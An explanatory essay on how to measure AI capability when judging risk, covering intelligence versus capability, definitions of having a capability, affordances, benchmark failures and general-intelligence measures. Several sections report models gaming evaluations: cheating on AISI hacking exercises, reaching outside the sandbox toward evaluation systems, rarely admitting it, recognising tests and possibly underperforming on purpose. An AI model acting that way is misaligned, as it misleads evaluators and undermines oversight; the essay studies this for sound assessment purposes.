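# How to measure AI capability when judging risk: general intelligence, task speed, and physical and destructive reach

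## Why judgements of AI risk need a measure of capability

An AI system's capability is what it can do under stated conditions, such as the tools it has and the time it may take. People who judge the risk of AI systems need some way to measure this. Some compare systems by general intelligence, roughly the ability to do many different tasks, including new ones. Others look at how wide a range of tasks a system can do, how long those tasks are, how fast it works, what it can affect in the physical world, or how much it could destroy. A system can rank high on one scale and low on another, so whether it looks dangerous can depend on which scale is used.

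Suppose an assessor must judge, before a new model is released, how dangerous it could be. The model is probably a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions, write code and follow instructions. It may also run as an agent, meaning that software around the model lets it act (run a command, open a web page, send a message), look at the result and choose its next step. The assessor will test the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Someone then has to compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of capability at which a company's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards.

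The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies released new models with additional safeguards in 2025, after tests before release could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. This uncertainty was enough reason to add safeguards, without proof that the models could give such help. The companies needed an upper limit on what a model could do for a particular sort of person, and an average score, which is fine for comparing products, is not much use for that.

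### The basic terms

An assessor infers a system's capability from its performance on particular tests, and the inference can be wrong. If a model answers 40 of 100 laboratory questions correctly, and 70 once somebody writes better instructions for it, then it was already capable of 70 and the first test underestimated it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. A model that recognises a test might perform below its capability, while one that exploits a loophole can score points for a task it never did. Tests can therefore underestimate or overestimate capability, and underestimating it is the worse mistake when judging risk.

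Propensity is what a system tends to do when it has the capability and the opportunity. CeSIA's *Intelligence*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, treats propensity as separate from how well a system does things and how many things it can do. This seems right, since a model that can write a convincing fraudulent email may refuse every request for one. In cases of misuse, a person supplies the bad intention, so the relevant propensity is the model's readiness to comply. The system's own tendencies matter much more when the danger is that it acts against its users' wishes.

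An affordance is a tool, permission, connection or resource that lets a system act on something. The same model has very different affordances in a chat window and on a company's servers with an administrator's password. A system's reach depends on both its capability and its affordances. Physical reach is what a system can bring about in the material world, through machines or through people. Destructive reach is the largest harm it could cause, or help someone cause, in given circumstances. An estimate of destructive reach means little unless it specifies those circumstances, including who has the system and what it can access.

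### "Capabilities" or "intelligence"

Public argument about AI risk mostly uses the word "intelligence" rather than any of these terms. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind and a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, thinks this is a mistake. In *When discussing AI risks, talk about capabilities, not intelligence*, posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2023, she proposes replacing "intelligence" with "capabilities" or "competence", and "superintelligence" with "super-competence", but only in discussions of catastrophic risk. She thinks researchers who want to study intelligence or real understanding should continue to do so.

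Her reasons are largely about how the word "intelligence" confuses discussion. People hear it and think of consciousness or human-like emotions, neither of which a system needs in order to be dangerous. Some associate it with harmful ideologies. Sceptics can dismiss each new achievement as not "true intelligence", when the worry was about what the system can do. People also associate the word more with skill at mathematics than with skill at politics, although skill at manipulation may matter more to whether a system could overpower humans. Finally, the idea is so abstract that it can become a mythical ideal no actual system could meet, whereas a level of competence is easier to specify.

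The complaint about abstraction matters most for measurement. CeSIA, which uses Krakovna's framing for most of its textbook, compares talking about intelligence without defining it to saying that an object "moved 5" without giving the unit. CeSIA instead asks what share of skilled people a system outperforms and on what share of cognitive tasks, questions that can at least have wrong answers.

Krakovna is concerned with *general* capabilities, and she gives two definitions of general AI. One is a system that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. The other is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wrote as a definition of intelligence and CeSIA quotes as one. Replacing "intelligence" with "capabilities" therefore keeps much the same concept. It avoids the older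 word's unwanted associations, which is worth something, but an assessor still has to decide how to measure general capability.

Her argument also depends on general capability, because neither of its two steps would hold for a system with one isolated skill. The first step is that the world is on track to develop generally capable systems within a few decades, and the second is that such systems are likely to outcompete or overpower humans. Her precedent for overpowering is what humans did to other species. She allows that some animals may be more intelligent than people in various ways, but people had language and technology and could use them to reshape the environment.

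The first reader to object beneath the post argued that people who are told the danger lies in capabilities will ask why anyone would build an AI that is highly capable at deception, when it would seem safer not to. The reader's answer was that developers may not get to choose, because some ways of creating capabilities are open-ended and could produce deception by accident. This could happen through instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to call for the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources or avoiding interference. But the reader thought that once the argument depends on this, "intelligence" is the better name for the subject.

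Krakovna partly agreed. She accepted that people might assume capabilities are uncorrelated and that developers can leave out the bad ones. But she thought this assumption was fairly easy to rebut, since a language model that is useful to people and good at modelling the world learns deception as a side effect, and she cited examples from Microsoft's Bing chatbot. She also doubted that the term "intelligence" would persuade this audience any better, because people who think developers can avoid building deceptive systems often reject instrumental convergence too. She named the AI researcher Yann LeCun as an example. Her answer seems fair on the question of persuasion, but it leaves open how strongly capabilities are correlated. A few chatbot transcripts can't establish that, so it needs to be tested.

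Another commenter wanted a mixture of phrases, with "cognitive ability" prominent among them, because it makes clearer why these capabilities so often go together. In this commenter's view, the phrase also keeps attention on minds rather than on capabilities such as a robotic arm's strength, which are not what the worry is about. By contrast, the security specialist Schneier (2023), in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, had been concerned that AI and robotics affect the world directly and physically, and that they are vulnerable to class breaks, in which one flaw lets an attacker into every system of the same kind.

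The two positions are largely compatible. *The Two Axes of Robot Classification*, the Foundation for American Innovation's guide for people who draft bills about robots, locates autonomy in the control system rather than the hardware, because the same robot operates at different levels of autonomy with different software. So the commenter is right that the arm's strength is not the interesting variable, since it stays the same while the software improves. Schneier is also right that the software does nothing physical until somebody connects it to an arm. Measuring only cognition or only hardware would therefore miss part of the problem.

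### Five systems to try the measures on

*There is no IQ for AI*, another post from the same circles, attributes most disagreement about AI safety strategy to an inability to forecast how dangerous future systems will be. It identifies the belief that AI will reach predictable thresholds of intelligence as one source of the disagreement. Considering five very different systems makes it easier to judge whether a single scale of intelligence could work for risk.

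The chess engine is the classic narrow system. CeSIA puts AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, above 100% of humans on roughly 0.01% of cognitive tasks. (The percentages are illustrations more than measurements, as nobody has a list of all cognitive tasks.)

A traditional computer worm copies itself from machine to machine through a security flaw, without a person controlling it. It follows a fixed set of instructions and has nothing anyone would call understanding.

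The protein-design model proposes sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, that should fold into a particular shape or do a particular job. It can design molecules that no one has seen before, but making them requires a laboratory and somebody who knows how to use one.

A pre-programmed factory robot is a more useful test case than one that learns, because it has strength and almost no cognition. It welds or lifts by following motions that engineers have worked out in advance. Most robots were like this for about 70 years, according to Fortune (2026), which reports on a conference where Stephanie Zhan, an investor, and Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild AI, argued that learning systems have made the approach obsolete. They may be right about new robots, though both have a financial interest in the claim.

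The last of the five is the frontier language-model agent, where "frontier" means among the most capable of its time. It is by far the broadest, but its abilities are uneven. Bengio and colleagues described leading systems in early 2026 as "jagged" because they could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but still struggled to count the objects in a picture.

The table ranks the five systems from 1 (highest) to 5 (lowest). The ranks are rough judgements about each system as people ordinarily use it. Speed is relative to a skilled person doing the same job.

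| System | Intelligence | Breadth | Speed | Physical reach | Destructive reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Computer worm | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Protein-design model | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Factory robot | 5 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Language-model agent | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Many of these entries are debatable. The agent ranks second on physical reach, behind the robot, because it has no body and acts through whoever reads its output. If it had an email account and a budget to hire people, it would probably overtake the robot without becoming more intelligent. The worm ranks above the protein-design model on destructive reach because it needs no expert help, but the order might well reverse if the user were a trained biologist with a laboratory and bad intentions.

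### What it means for one measure to track another

The claim that intelligence tracks danger, which the agent's row may seem to support, could mean at least three different things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

In the strictest sense, one measure tracks another if, whenever system A is above system B on the first, A is also above B on the second. A single reversal rules this out. The chess engine is above the worm on intelligence but below it on destructive reach, so intelligence does not strictly track destructive reach across these five systems. It might still do so within a narrower group, such as language-model agents with identical tools, and that could be enough for an assessor who compares only systems of that kind.

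A looser sense is correlation, where systems that are higher on one measure tend to be higher on the other, with exceptions. For ranks, the usual statistic is Spearman's coefficient,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of systems and $d$ is the difference between a system's two ranks. It runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. For intelligence and destructive reach in the table, the squared differences add up to 10, so $\rho$ is 0.5. Leave out the agent, rank the remaining four afresh, and it falls to 0. Put the agent back and swap the worm with the protein-design model on destructive reach, as the biologist's case would suggest, and it rises to 0.7. Five hand-picked systems can't tell anyone what the true correlation is. They do show how far the answer depends on which systems go into the sample and what circumstances the assessor assumes,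 and this is just as true of a correlation across fifty real models.

The hardest sense to establish is a causal link, where raising one quantity while holding everything else fixed also raises the other. Two quantities can be correlated without such a link if they share a cause. Krakovna expects planning, deception, scientific skill and the rest to develop together because all of them probably increase with scale, meaning the size of models and the computing power and data that go into them. This common cause would make skill at mathematics a decent warning sign for skill at deception even if neither produced the other. But the warning sign could stop working if a developer trained a model heavily on mathematics problems, since that could raise its mathematics score without making it any better at deception.

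An assessor can use a correlation between capability and risk to choose which models to examine more closely, as long as it holds for models like the ones being assessed. Reducing the risk requires knowing what causes it. If an agent could do great harm mainly because it has a password to a company's servers, taking away the password will help more than switching to a slightly less intelligent model.

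## What it takes to show that a system has a capability

An assessor has to know what each system can do before comparing them on any scale, and a failed test often doesn't settle this. Suppose a model answers 5% of a set of chemistry questions correctly when someone simply types them in. It may have little knowledge of chemistry, or it may have a good deal but misinterpret what kind of answer the questioner wants, or refuse such questions because of its training.

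### Succeeding when it tries

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose a definition that distinguishes these cases. Roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X were it to try. Philosophers call this a conditional analysis because it explains an ability by what would happen if some condition held.

The two philosophers reach their definition by showing what is wrong with simpler ones. A single success proves very little. They imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every fragment of text at random. It has some chance of producing any answer, but nobody would say that it can do chemistry. Reliable success isn't enough either. Their character Kevin separates Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake, but only because he has seen these vases before and memorised the labels. Similarly, a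 model told to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly without adding anything.

BERT, an early language model, scored highly on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy and colleagues found in 2019 that a few rules of thumb, such as answering yes when the two sentences shared enough words, largely explained the scores. BERT did much worse on examples they wrote so that these rules gave the wrong answer.

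Under Harding and Sharadin's full definition, a model can do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, the following holds reliably across the relevant questions: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it aims at X, then it succeeds at X. The background conditions include the prompt (the text a user gives the model) and the software around the model. "Trying" is shorthand for the best explanation being that the model aims at X, and Harding and Sharadin don't assume that a model wants anything.

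They also suggest a way to check whether a model is trying to do a task. If a model is really adding, its answer should change when someone replaces 23 with 24, and stay the same when someone writes "plus" instead of the plus sign. A model told to output 57 fails the first check. A model told to pick a random number between 50 and 60 may also output 57, but its answer will vary when the wording changes.

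Suppose a model gets 5% of the chemistry questions right with a plain prompt and 80% with a prompt that includes a few solved examples. On this definition, it had the capability all along, because the definition requires only that *some* set of conditions brings it out. Its successes wouldn't count if the prompt gave away the answers, because the model would then be copying rather than doing chemistry.

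A model that reaches 80% only after extra training is a harder case. Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so for them the extra training produces a new model, and the 80% strictly belongs to that new model. But they consider it indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability if the extra training took very little computing power compared with the original training. They suggest measuring how hard a capability is to bring out by the amount of computing power needed.

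When judging risk, the cost of the training needed to bring out a capability seems more important than whether the capability belongs to the original model or the retrained one. If a developer has published a model's parameters, anyone with the skill and a modest budget can train it further, so an assessor should count any capability that cheap training brings out. If the training would cost as much as building a new model, the original adds little to the danger.

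The same reasoning applies to refusals. Developers often have people compare a model's answers, then train the model towards the kind they prefer. Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly leaves harmful capabilities in place and makes the model less likely to attempt harmful tasks. Their evidence is that the right prompts get around this training and a little further training undoes it. A refusal is therefore evidence about propensity, and an assessor who scores it as a wrong answer is confusing propensity with capability.

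They admit that their definition has trouble with a model whose safety training worked so perfectly that no prompt could make it attempt hate speech. It seems natural to say that such a model has lost the ability, yet it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. One fix is to count a model as having an ability only if some action actually available to it would produce the result. The problem is real, but an assessor is unlikely to face it because it arises only when safety training works perfectly.

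*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows the distinction underlying this section, between competence and performance, from linguistics and psychology, where it predates language models. Competence is what a creature knows, and performance is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. Babies, for example, know that unsupported objects fall, but their hands are too clumsy to show it. They drop their toys as if they had no idea, but when psychologists stage a puppet show in which an object floats without support, they stare at it for longer, as if surprised.

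Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but that might only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. That is much better evidence that he lacked the ability than a failure to speak would have been. Likewise, a model's failure is stronger evidence that it lacks a capability if the assessor has first tried to remove other obstacles.

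Comparing two models fairly may mean giving them different prompts. Harding and Sharadin recommend finding the conditions under which each does best, since a prompt that suits one may handicap another. This is sensible, but it makes the comparison depend on how long somebody searched for each model's best prompt.

### What a system can do now and what it could come to do

An agent's prompt may matter less than its tools. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023) describes three levels of capability that differ in which affordances an assessor considers.

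- **Absolute capabilities** are everything the system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances.
- **Contextual capabilities** are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has.
- **Reachable capabilities** are its contextual capabilities plus whatever it could do with further affordances that it could obtain from where it is.

A chatbot that is saved on a disk but hasn't been loaded has the absolute capability to chat but not the contextual one. A capability can also be reachable. For example, a model like GPT-4 that can't add two six-digit numbers itself but can browse the web could find an online calculator.

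Suppose we are worried that a model will copy a company's payroll file from another machine on the office network, and we compare the same model in three set-ups. In the first, it has no tools and can only produce text. It may be able to write the right commands, but it can't run them, so its contextual capability is limited to giving advice. The commands could copy the file only if a person ran them on a computer with access to the payroll machine.

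Next, somebody gives the model a shell, a program for running typed commands, on a machine with no connection to the payroll machine. The model can now search files, write and test programs, and read the error message when a command fails and try again. This greatly expands its contextual capabilities, but it still can't get the payroll file if the isolation holds.

In the last set-up, the two machines are connected, and an employee has left a password for the payroll machine in a settings file. Copying the payroll file is a reachable capability, because the model can find the password, log in and copy the file. It is not yet a contextual capability, because the model doesn't have the password at the start. The model's absolute capabilities are the same in all three set-ups, because its parameters haven't changed.

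An assessor may not know which set-up the model is in. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes a test at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) that no one could solve because staff had set it up wrongly. One model kept trying, and it wrote and ran code on an outside service on the open internet to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert. AISI said that it did no damage but could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure. The capabilities a model can reach depend partly on other people's mistakes, which nobody has fully listed.

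Absolute capability has its own problem, because "any hypothetical set of affordances" covers too much. A weak model with a phone line to a team of expert chemists can get almost any chemistry done. Harding and Sharadin's condition about trying doesn't fully exclude this case, since the model might well be trying to get the result. It is more useful to ask how much worse the same arrangement would do with a simpler program in place of the model.

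The two frameworks also differ on what counts as part of the system being tested. Harding and Sharadin treat the prompt as a background condition, whereas Sharkey and colleagues count a developer's standing instructions as part of the system. In their example, a model has no skill at hacking until someone adds documentation for hacking software to those instructions. Either convention works, as long as the assessor reports the prompt and tools along with the score. Sharkey and colleagues want auditors to examine any proposal to change a system's affordances, and the payroll example shows why testing the unchanged model wouldn't be enough.

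### From tasks to a score

Most evidence about capability comes from benchmarks. Raji and colleagues (2021) define a benchmark as a set of tasks and a scoring rule that a community of researchers adopts as a shared way to compare methods. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) changes the definition to refer to users who rely on the benchmark to make decisions, rather than researchers. Under this definition, benchmark makers have to do considerably more, because a researcher may only need to know whether a new method beats an old one, but someone deciding whether to release a system needs to know what the score implies outside the test.

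Building a benchmark starts with choosing tasks. If Kevin's job is to spot fake Ming vases, testing him on vases from the Yuan dynasty is informative only to the extent that the two kinds are alike. The makers then need a scoring rule, such as comparing each answer with a key, running a program to see if it works, or asking people to judge. Even automatic scoring can go wrong. Much of GPT-4's apparent decline on a coding task between two versions came from a superficial change in how it formatted its code, which the scoring rule couldn't handle.

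Test makers often add a human baseline, the score that people get on the same tasks. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* explains why a good one is hard to design. People, unlike algorithms, get tired over many trials. A driver looking for pedestrians also can't set aside everything else they know about streets, while a program trained to recognise pedestrians may know nothing else. The choice of people matters at least as much as the design. According to Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, models reach "superhuman" scores on many benchmarks by beating average human accuracy. In organic chemistry, that average is easy to beat and is a poor guide to what a trained chemist could do without the model.

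### Why scores come out too high or too low

A score is too high when the model gets answers right without using the capability being tested. The best-known cause is contamination, where the training data included the test questions, often with their answers. This easily happens by accident, because language models learn from huge amounts of internet text and many benchmarks are public. Harding and Sharadin cite work by Kıcıman and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect. Researchers can check for memorisation by seeing whether a model can complete a test item from part of it, or by testing the model on newly written questions of the same kind.

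Training on similar tasks has a subtler effect, which *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) compares to teaching to the test. A model that has practised thousands of problems in a benchmark's style has become better at such problems, so its score may be accurate for them. The mistake is to take the score as evidence of a wider ability that the practice didn't improve.

Agents can also raise their scores by breaking the rules. AISI gave five leading models hacking exercises in which they had to find a hidden string of text, with 475 runs for each model. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the models' cheating rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. For example, models searched the internet for solutions or attacked systems outside the exercise. These rates are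 lower bounds because the automated monitor may have missed some cases. More capable models didn't cheat more often, and AISI attributes the differences largely to how developers trained them.

A model that cheats by breaking out of its test environment to get the hidden string hasn't shown that it can solve the exercise, so counting the run as a success makes the score wrong. Deleting the run would correct the score but discard evidence that the model can break out, which may be more worrying. Asking the models what happened isn't a reliable check, since they admitted to wrongdoing less than half the time.

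Keeping the questions secret helps prevent contamination but makes it harder for other researchers to check or learn from the test. McGregor and colleagues examined 26 popular benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead the people relying on it, and 196 remedies. All 26 had significant weaknesses in at least one of the five areas scored, which include correctness and how long a benchmark stays useful. The scoring is partly a matter of judgement. When five of the researchers separately scored the same benchmark, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 remedies.

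When a model's score is too low, the cause is usually weak elicitation. Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's best performance through prompting, tools and extra training. Solved examples in the prompt can show a model which task to attempt, and asking it to reason step by step can make it more likely to succeed. Harding and Sharadin also cite a finding that changing how the software splits text into fragments significantly improved models' scores on a set of abstract puzzles. Few people would have guessed that this setting mattered, so it's hard to be sure that no others like it remain.

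A model might also underperform deliberately, for example because it has learned that high scores lead to restrictions. To underperform only on tests, it would have to recognise them. Deliberate underperformance may be getting harder to detect. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

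Under the conditional analysis, a model that fails deliberately gives no evidence of inability, because it isn't trying. But the check for trying can miss deliberate failure. Suppose a model works out the correct sum and then adds one. Its answer changes when the numbers change and stays the same when someone rewords the question, so it passes the check. Since it also gets every sum wrong, an assessor who applied the check mechanically would conclude that it can't add.

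Harding and Sharadin allow for other checks, and they recommend looking at a model's internal workings where behaviour leaves the matter open. Deliberate mistakes that looked like ordinary ones would be much harder to catch than answers that are always exactly one too high, which are obviously suspicious. An assessor can briefly train a copy of the model on correct answers. If the copy's score jumps after very little training, the model probably had the ability already.

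### Whether the test measures the right thing

A benchmark can avoid all these problems and still measure something other than what its name suggests. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The term comes from psychology, where researchers have long measured traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. Raji and colleagues were among those who raised this concern about AI benchmarks in 2021. They argued, among other things, that which test is suitable depends on where people will use the model.

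A multiple-choice test on laboratory methods, meant to show whether a model could help a novice make a dangerous virus, can be judged on four kinds of validity. The questions may look relevant, which psychologists call face validity. The test has convergent validity if models that do well on it also do well on other measures of the same ability, such as a trial in which novices work with the model's help. It has divergent validity if it isn't just another measure of something else, such as general reading skill. Ecological validity depends on how closely the test resembles real use. The multiple-choice format does badly on this because a novice with a failed experiment isn't given four possible explanations to choose from.

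Assessors can't always test a capability directly, and the evidence is often most indirect for the capabilities that could do the most harm. Harding and Sharadin list some capabilities that can't be benchmarked at all. There is no answer key for a scientific discovery that no one has made, and it could be dangerous even to produce a model that can create a new pathogen.

Kearns looks for a way out in combining many imperfect tests. Suppose a model's score on each test is

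$$s_j = c + b + e_j,$$

where $c$ is the capability, $e_j$ is an error peculiar to test $j$, and $b$ is an error that all the tests share. If the separate errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 10 points, then averaging 25 tests brings it down to $10/\sqrt{25}$, or 2 points. Averaging does nothing to $b$, though. If the developer trained the model on material resembling all 25 tests, the average will be precise and still too high.

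Kearns therefore proposes a more elaborate statistical model. Existing methods from social science estimate hidden capabilities from benchmark scores but leave out the size of the language models. Since bigger models do better on most benchmarks, these estimates can reflect little more than size. Methods from computer science use the relation between size and performance but don't account for measurement error. In Kearns's model, size helps to predict capabilities, and capabilities predict scores with some error. On a large set of public results, it fitted the data better than the social-science method and predicted scores on benchmarks it hadn't been fitted to more accurately than the computer-science one. This is good evidence that the estimates capture more than the quirks of particular tests, but it doesn't show that they capture the ability to do harm unless some of the tests are relevant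 to that ability.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. On a pass-or-fail benchmark, a model that produces two mild insults in 100 trials gets the same score as one that produces two sets of working instructions for a bomb.

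The review also found that 81% of the benchmarks test only for known risks that their makers defined in advance, and that about a third list the risks they leave out. Many of the benchmarks count refusals, so they measure propensity more than capability. A company may want to know how often its model refuses ordinary users, but the refusal rate is a poor measure of how much harm the model could do for somebody who gets past the refusals.

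Yu and colleagues suggest making refusal rates more informative by multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. If a model complies with 2% of requests of some harmful kind, and one request in 10,000 is of that kind, then about two in every million requests will lead to a harmful answer. This is a reasonable way to estimate everyday exposure. It would be misleading for rare catastrophes, because a determined person can ask again. If each rewording has an independent 2% chance of working, 35 attempts give

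$$1 - 0.98^{35} \approx 0.51,$$

slightly better than even odds. Harding and Sharadin make a related point about reliability, which is that for some harmful capabilities a single situation in which the model succeeds may be enough to worry about.

### What imperfect tests can still establish

A defender of benchmarks can accept nearly all of this and still argue that a flawed test may rank systems correctly, just as a bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy still shows which of two people weighs more. The defender can also argue that the test may show the minimum each system can do.

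The comparison works when the error is about the same for every system, but the error often differs between AI models. Suppose one model scores 60 with a standard prompt and 62 with the best known prompt, while another scores 50 and 75. The standard test ranks them in the wrong order. Cheating can also distort a ranking, since cheating rates in AISI's exercises differed by about six percentage points between models. Large gaps in scores are safer to rely on than small ones, particularly if they persist across several tests with different weaknesses.

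The claim about lower bounds is stronger, and the conditional analysis supports it. If having a capability means succeeding reliably under *some* set of conditions, then finding one such set is enough to prove it, however clumsy the rest of the testing was. An assessor who wants a lower bound therefore has to rule out contamination and cheating to make sure the successes are genuine, but doesn't need to find the best prompt, because a better prompt could only raise the result.

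For a decision about release, however, the upper limit on what a model can do usually matters more, and failed attempts are only weak evidence of that limit. If a model fails all of 100 independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be almost 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even this limit applies only to that task with those prompts and tools. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release because models increasingly recognise tests. To claim that outsiders won't get more out of a model than its testers did, a company would have to try about as hard as those outsiders could, with the same tools and as much extra training as they could do.

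## What definitions of general intelligence count and leave out

A well-run test can show that a model has a particular capability, but testing for general intelligence requires first deciding what counts as having it. Six definitions are worth comparing because they disagree on points that matter when judging risk. They differ on whether a faster system is more intelligent, how many kinds of task a system must be able to do, and whether it needs any physical skills.

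### Universal intelligence

The most abstract definition is the one that Krakovna borrowed from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which is about achieving goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned it into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment, $\mu$, is anything that takes in the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards, such as a game or a simulated office. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\mu$, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the environment's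 weight. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts.

Suppose only three environments existed. In the first, the agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. In the second, it can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward now, or climb up for a larger one a moment later. The third is chess. If the shortest programs for these environments were 3, 5 and 20 bits long (invented figures), their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and about one in a million.

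A chess engine that plays perfectly and earns nothing elsewhere scores about 0.00000095. A simple learning program might discover the trick of alternating, be too short-sighted to climb the slide often, and fail completely at chess. Its score is

$$\tfrac{1}{8}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{32}\times 0.2 + 2^{-20}\times 0 \approx 0.131,$$

which is more than 130,000 times the engine's. If it learned to climb every time, it would score 0.156. Learning perfect chess as well would add less than a millionth.

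Scores on Legg and Hutter's measure therefore depend almost entirely on breadth, and they say that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low. The measure ignores working speed. The agent and the environment take turns, so an agent that spends a year on each move scores the same as one that spends a millisecond, although an agent that needs fewer turns to learn scores higher. Legg and Hutter deliberately leave out computing resources. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

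The agent only sends and receives signals, which might move a robotic arm or print text. Physical skill counts to the extent that it consists of choosing the right signals, while the arm's strength is effectively part of the environment.

Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment. Legg and Hutter offer it as a definition rather than a test. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) also object to the weights. They estimate that the 16 or so environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less would have about 95% of the weight, so a genius who did badly in those simple environments would score poorly. The weights also depend on the choice of reference machine, which is roughly the programming language used to describe the environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects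 Occam's razor as a justification for the formula.

The weighting is a serious drawback for judging risk. Describing a company's network or a virology laboratory takes far more than 4 bits, so two agents could have almost the same $\Upsilon$ even if only one of them could break into the network. Legg and Hutter point out that an agent with a very high score must perform reasonably well in many complex environments, but that doesn't help much in comparing two real systems.

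Hernández-Orallo and Dowe designed an "anytime" test that should work for very slow and very fast systems. An examiner can stop it at any moment and get an approximate score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. The test limits the number of turns, leaves out environments where the agent's actions don't affect its rewards, and adjusts the difficulty to the agent's level. Its measure of complexity also accounts for how long the environment takes to respond.

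Two of the four versions of the test include time. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) explains one way this could favor a faster agent. If the agent has a fixed amount of physical time in an environment, it can gather observations very quickly, even by moving at random, and spend the rest of the time using what it has learned.

*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) also favours efficient agents but recommends measuring time in units that don't depend on the hardware, such as processor instructions. Moving a program to a chip ten times as fast would then leave its score unchanged. This makes sense for comparing programs, but an assessor of risk also needs to know the time in seconds, because the program on the faster chip could do ten times as much before anyone intervened.

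### Learning efficiency and the ARC tests

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, uses a different kind of efficiency, defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. According to Krakauer's summary in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Chollet objects that ordinary benchmarks measure skill, which a system can gain from enough training data without any general capacity to reason.

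Suppose two students get the same mark in a Portuguese exam, one after 50 lessons and the other after 1,000. They are equally skilled, but the first seems to be a much better learner. That comparison is unfair if she already spoke Spanish, which is why Chollet's definition of intelligence takes starting knowledge into account.

Chollet's ARC tests apply this idea by using puzzles that the test taker hasn't seen before. In ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely on ideas that people acquire early in life, such as objects, counting and symmetry.

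ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, uses small video games without any instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do and what the goal is. According to *Schema* (2026), there are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for the organisers' own tests, and 55 private ones for a competition. The scoring rule in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) compares the number of actions $a$ that a system takes to finish a level with the number $h$ that a good first-time human player takes:

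$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right).$$

If the person needs 10 actions, a system that needs 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. A level's weight is its number, so the third level counts three times as much as the first. A system that matches the person on the first two levels of a three-level game and fails the last gets (1 + 2)/(1 + 2 + 3), or 50%, for the game.

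As Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, points out, only actions count, and a system can think for as long as it likes between them. ARC-AGI-3 thus measures how quickly a system learns in actions and ignores its working speed. (Entrants in the competition do have a time limit, nine hours on a single graphics processor.)

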